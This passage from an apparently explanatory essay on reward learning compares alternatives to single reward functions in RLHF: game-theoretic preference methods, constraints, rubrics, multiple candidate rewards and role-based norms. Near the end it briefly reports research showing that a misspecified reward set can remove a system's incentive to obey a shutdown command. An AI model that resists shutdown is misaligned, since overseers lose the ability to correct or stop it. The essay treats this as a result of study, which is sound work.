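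Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) show in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one agent can find such a solution by playing against itself. The agent produces several trajectories, a person or a preference model compares them, and each trajectory's score is its win rate against the others. If the agent always flies B, A has a win rate of 60%, so the agent starts flying A more often. Once it reaches the 3:2:1 mixture, every manoeuvre wins half the time, so the agent gains nothing by changing. The agent still maximises a score, but the score depends on its current behaviour.

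The comparisons can cover whole trajectories, so the method also allows judgements that depend on the past. In one simulated test, the agent had to earn as much as possible in the first three-quarters of a trajectory without its return crossing a threshold in the last quarter. Swamy and colleagues report that their method generally learned more efficiently than methods that fit a reward function. Programs supplied the preferences, so these results don't show how often people's judgements take these forms.

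*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also explains a guarantee for groups. Suppose each person values every reply between 0 and 1 and compares replies according to the Bradley–Terry model, and let k be the inverse temperature, so a larger k means fewer mistakes. For large k, the best possible average value is at most about k/2 times what the equilibrium achieves, and no method that sees one comparison from each person can guarantee better. Picking the reply with the highest fitted reward can lose about twice as much or more. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) add that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model can make the worst case for RLHF and DPO grow exponentially with k, or even without limit, depending on which pairs people compare. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

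Evidence of a practical benefit is weaker. Munos and colleagues compared methods on text summaries, with a language model as the judge. One of their Nash-trained models beat the model trained on a fitted reward about 60% of the time, but they warn that the comparison was not a fair test of which approach is better.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a score with a cyclic part. In its simplest form, the cyclic part places each reply on a circle. If three replies have equal scores and are a third of a turn apart, each beats the next about 70% of the time. A fourth reply with a high enough score can still beat all three, which a purely cyclic model can't always represent.

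On a benchmark of reply quality, the combined model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 70.95%, compared with 70.10% for a plain score and 70.08% for the best purely cyclic model. Removing parts of the combined model changed its average by similar amounts, and sometimes raised it, so this gain is little evidence about cycles. Language models that Huang and colleagues trained with the full method did noticeably better in some tests. On one set of hard prompts, they won 46.8% of comparisons, compared with 40.9% for a plain score. But the full method also changed the training schedule, and GPT models judged the results.

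Before choosing a game-theoretic method, a practitioner should therefore check that there are large, repeatable cycles and that random choice is acceptable. Random choice may suit a system that suggests story ideas, but a pilot's inability to rank three manoeuvres doesn't mean the pilot wants the aircraft to pick one at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* notes another problem, which is that adding a slightly altered copy of an option can change the equilibrium.

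If a cycle comes from mixing several consistent rankings, several rewards may work better than one. The same survey describes work by Daniel Halpern and others, who fit a small set of rewards whose combined choices match the observed answers. For a pilot who ranks the manoeuvres A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B on different days, three rewards reproduce the cycle exactly. The system can then prompt the pilot for that day's ranking. With a group, it can offer each person a suitable option, unless everyone has to share one.

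### Limits and priorities

An evaluator may have settled preferences that no single sum of rewards captures, because one aim has a limit or takes priority over another. The designer can then fit a separate reward for each aim and maximise one while keeping another above a minimum.

Algorithms usually enforce a minimum by putting a price on missing it. Return to the three flights that scored 10 for speed and 1 for smoothness, 5 and 5, and 1 and 10, and suppose smoothness must be at least 4. With a price of λ, each flight's score is

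speed + λ × (smoothness − 4)

The algorithm raises λ when smoothness is below the limit and lowers it when smoothness is above it. At λ = 1, the fast and gentle flights both score 7 and the balanced one scores 6, so the agent never chooses the balanced flight. It meets the limit by flying fast two-thirds of the time and gently one-third of the time, which gives an average smoothness of exactly 4 and an average speed of 7.

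That is the right answer if the limit applies to an average, such as fuel use over a month. If every flight has to be smooth enough, the designer should instead count the flights that score below 4 and limit the expected count to zero. The balanced flight is then the best of the three. This limit requires a running total of smoothness in the state, so dropping the single sum doesn't always remove the need for memory.

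Strict priorities are harder to use with fitted rewards, which contain small errors and almost never tie exactly. A difference of 0.001 in estimated safety could then override any difference in speed. Treating small differences in safety as ties can produce a cycle, as the pilot's two-point rule for roughness did. A fixed minimum for safety avoids such cycles, because the agent can compare all the flights that meet it by speed alone.

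In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Josef Dai and others trained a language model to maximise helpfulness while limiting harm. Evaluators compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers reported improvements on both. Limits can also be combined with direct methods, as in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which builds on contrastive preference learning to train safe policies.

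This approach works best when the evaluator can name the aims, judge them separately, and say how much of one is enough. Its advantage over a weighted sum is clearest when the evaluator would reject any flight that fell below the limit, however good it was otherwise. If the evaluator would accept a slightly rougher flight for a large gain in speed, a steep penalty may describe their view better than a limit.

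### Writing down what the evaluator can state

When an evaluator can state a requirement, writing it down is faster than having the system learn it from comparisons. A pilot may be unable to define good handling but still know that a flight must stay above the safe altitude. A rubric gives the system such requirements as written criteria, which a program or a language model can check one by one.

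Vijay Viswanathan and others tested this approach in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models* (2025). They generated a checklist for each instruction, scored replies item by item, and used the scores to train a model. Of the methods they compared, only the checklist method improved the model on all five benchmarks. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and others also found that detailed criteria gave better results in medicine and science than having a language model give each answer one overall rating. Rubrics suit such tasks because many of the requirements are explicit. Neither study shows that a rubric can replace comparisons when the evaluator's standard is mostly tacit.

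Words can also be used to choose what a reward function measures, and comparisons to set the weights. In the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, one language model plays a person with a stake in the task and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task and write a small set of measurable features. For pandemic rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. To determine the weights, an evaluator compares made-up totals for the features instead of watching simulated lockdowns. At most two features differ between the options.

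As in the insulin-dosing task, rewards built this way came much closer to the true reward than ones a language model wrote directly. They also matched or outperformed methods that compared real trajectories. When a language model wrote the whole function, giving it an extremely detailed description of the true reward often helped no more than giving it no description. No people answered the comparisons, but the judges in Dawes's studies knew which cues mattered, which suggests the division could work for people too.

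A rubric only adds information if its criteria are good, and adding up the marks again assumes fixed exchange rates between them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof by Luise Ge and others that a weighted sum of given features, fitted to comparisons, can rank one reply above another even when everyone prefers the second. This happens because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

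A practitioner should usually write down any hard requirement the evaluators are sure of, and use comparisons for the rest. If evaluators keep preferring flights that score badly on the rubric, the practitioner should look for a missing criterion before adjusting the weights.

### Keeping several candidates and asking when it matters

Even if a suitable reward exists, the answers may fit several candidates. The system can give each candidate a probability instead of choosing one, and update the probabilities as it learns more.

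*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, treats a reward that a designer has written by hand as evidence of what the designer wants. The method assumes that the designer chose the reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. In the paper's example, the designer thought about grass and dirt but not lava. Many values for lava are consistent with the written reward, so a cautious robot that meets lava goes around it. The same caution would make the robot avoid a harmless new surface. The tests were small simulations.

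A system that can reach the evaluator can instead ask what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and others, 2016) describes this as an assistance game, in which the person knows the reward, the machine doesn't, and both try to maximise it. Suppose an aircraft can take its usual route, worth 0, or a shortcut. Candidate reward functions with a total probability of 70% make the shortcut worth 10, and the rest make it worth −40. The shortcut's expected value is −5, so if the aircraft doesn't ask, it should take the usual route. If asking reduces the reward by 1 and the pilot's answer shows which route is better, asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, which is higher than that of choosing either route without asking.

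If the chance of the bad outcome is only 1%, taking the shortcut without asking is worth 9.5 and asking first is worth 8.9, so the aircraft should take the shortcut without asking. Asking also has no value if the candidates disagree about how good the shortcut is but all rank it above the usual route. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar idea to choose comparisons. When they assume error-free answers, they consider only pairs where the remaining candidates disagree about which option is better, and ask about the pair with the widest disagreement.

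All this assumes that the evaluator's true reward is among the candidates. Suppose a system for the landing example considers only rewards that give one number to a smooth step and another to a rough one. It starts with equal probabilities for which is higher, then receives 20 answers to each of the five decisive pairs, all following the evaluator's ranking. Under the Bradley–Terry model at temperature 1, it now assigns a probability of less than one in a thousand to a rough step being worth more than a smooth one. After a gust makes the first step rough, the system will therefore wrongly fly the second one smoothly, without asking the evaluator.

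More answers increase the system's confidence in this mistake. In a related result, Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that errors in the set of possible rewards can remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Adding the repaired reward, which subtracts 2 for a change between steps, to the candidates solves the problem quickly. After ten answers, two for each pair, the answers are more than 100 times as likely under this reward as under the best of the others. But someone has to think of adding it, so a system should also check whether its best candidate predicts the answers well, which free scores for whole flights would reveal. If it doesn't, the system should defer to the evaluator even when its candidates agree.

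Keeping several candidate reward functions makes most sense when mistakes would be serious, the evaluator is available, and the designer can list the open questions. Most of the support for this approach comes from mathematical models and small simulations. It requires more computation than training on one reward function because the system has to plan for every candidate.

### Reasons, values and roles

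The remedies so far still take the evaluator's preferences as the target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is a mistake because people's preferences come from their values and reasons, which a record of their choices leaves out.

Suppose a pilot prefers to touch down far along the runway, either because the exit is at the far end or because the near end is damaged. Both reasons would lead to the same choices between landings at this airport. At an airport where the exit is near the start of an undamaged runway, a pilot who cares about the exit would prefer to touch down early, while one who was avoiding damage would have no reason to touch down late. Asking the pilot to compare more landings at the first airport won't show which reason is right, but asking why might.

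Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that a rational person doesn't have to maximise expected utility, and that utility theory provides no standard for which preferences are acceptable. A pilot could have perfectly consistent preferences and still rank saving a few minutes above the sleep of everyone under the flight path. Fitting a reward function to those preferences more accurately would not make them a better goal for the aircraft.

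One proposal is that AI systems should follow normative standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. For example, a system that helps train pilots might have to let students make small mistakes but take over before a dangerous one. It would follow that standard even with a student who preferred never to be interrupted. Different systems could have different standards, so nobody would need to merge everyone's values into one reward function.

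A defender of reward functions can reply that training still needs some score. To train a neural network on a standard such as "take over before a dangerous mistake", someone has to judge whether the system took over in time, and the algorithm has to turn those judgements into a signal. Even the methods that allow cycles score trajectories by their win rates. A reward can also take account of reasons if the state records them, as it could with the damage to the runway. On this view, a rough reward can be good enough if people keep checking the system's behaviour and correcting the reward.

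This reply is convincing about how to train a system, but it doesn't settle what counts as an error. If the fitted reward is the standard, any flight that scores well is a good flight. An agreed norm would give people grounds to reject a high-scoring flight and correct the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can therefore accept rewards as training tools without treating them as the goal.

Frequent correction works best when errors show up soon and people can undo them. A bad landing in a simulator does little harm. Flattery that leads someone to give up a job may not look like an error until much later, and withdrawing the model won't restore the job. For systems that can do this kind of harm, a practitioner should agree on standards before training and not rely on corrections alone. The case for role-based norms is mainly philosophical, and it doesn't show that negotiated standards produce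 better behaviour than carefully collected preferences. But it is strongest where a system affects people who never compare examples of its behaviour, because their interests can't enter the reward through their own answers.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Claim it drops | Claim it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | None; it only removes the separate reward network | Each reply has one latent score, and answers follow Bradley–Terry | It can't repair a score of the wrong form |
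| Contrastive preference learning | Answers follow partial return | A latent reward over transitions exists | The designer must know the discount factor, and the policy may not suit a new environment |
| History-dependent reward | The present transition is enough to determine the reward | The evaluator has a settled ordering | It needs more data or a good choice of memory |
| Pairwise preference model with a game | The options have a settled ordering | The chance of each answer is stable | The agent may have to choose at random |
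| A reward for each person or mood | One ordering covers all the answers | Each person or mood has a reward | Someone must choose which reward applies |
| Limits or priorities | One sum captures all the aims | Each aim has its own reward | Someone must name the aims and set the limits |
| Rubric | Comparisons alone are enough | A score can represent the standard | It misses what nobody can state |
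| Several candidate rewards | The answers single out one reward | The true reward is among the candidates | The system can become confidently wrong if it isn't |
| Norms for a role | The evaluator's preferences are the right target | People can judge whether behaviour meets the norms | People must agree on the norms, and training still needs a score |
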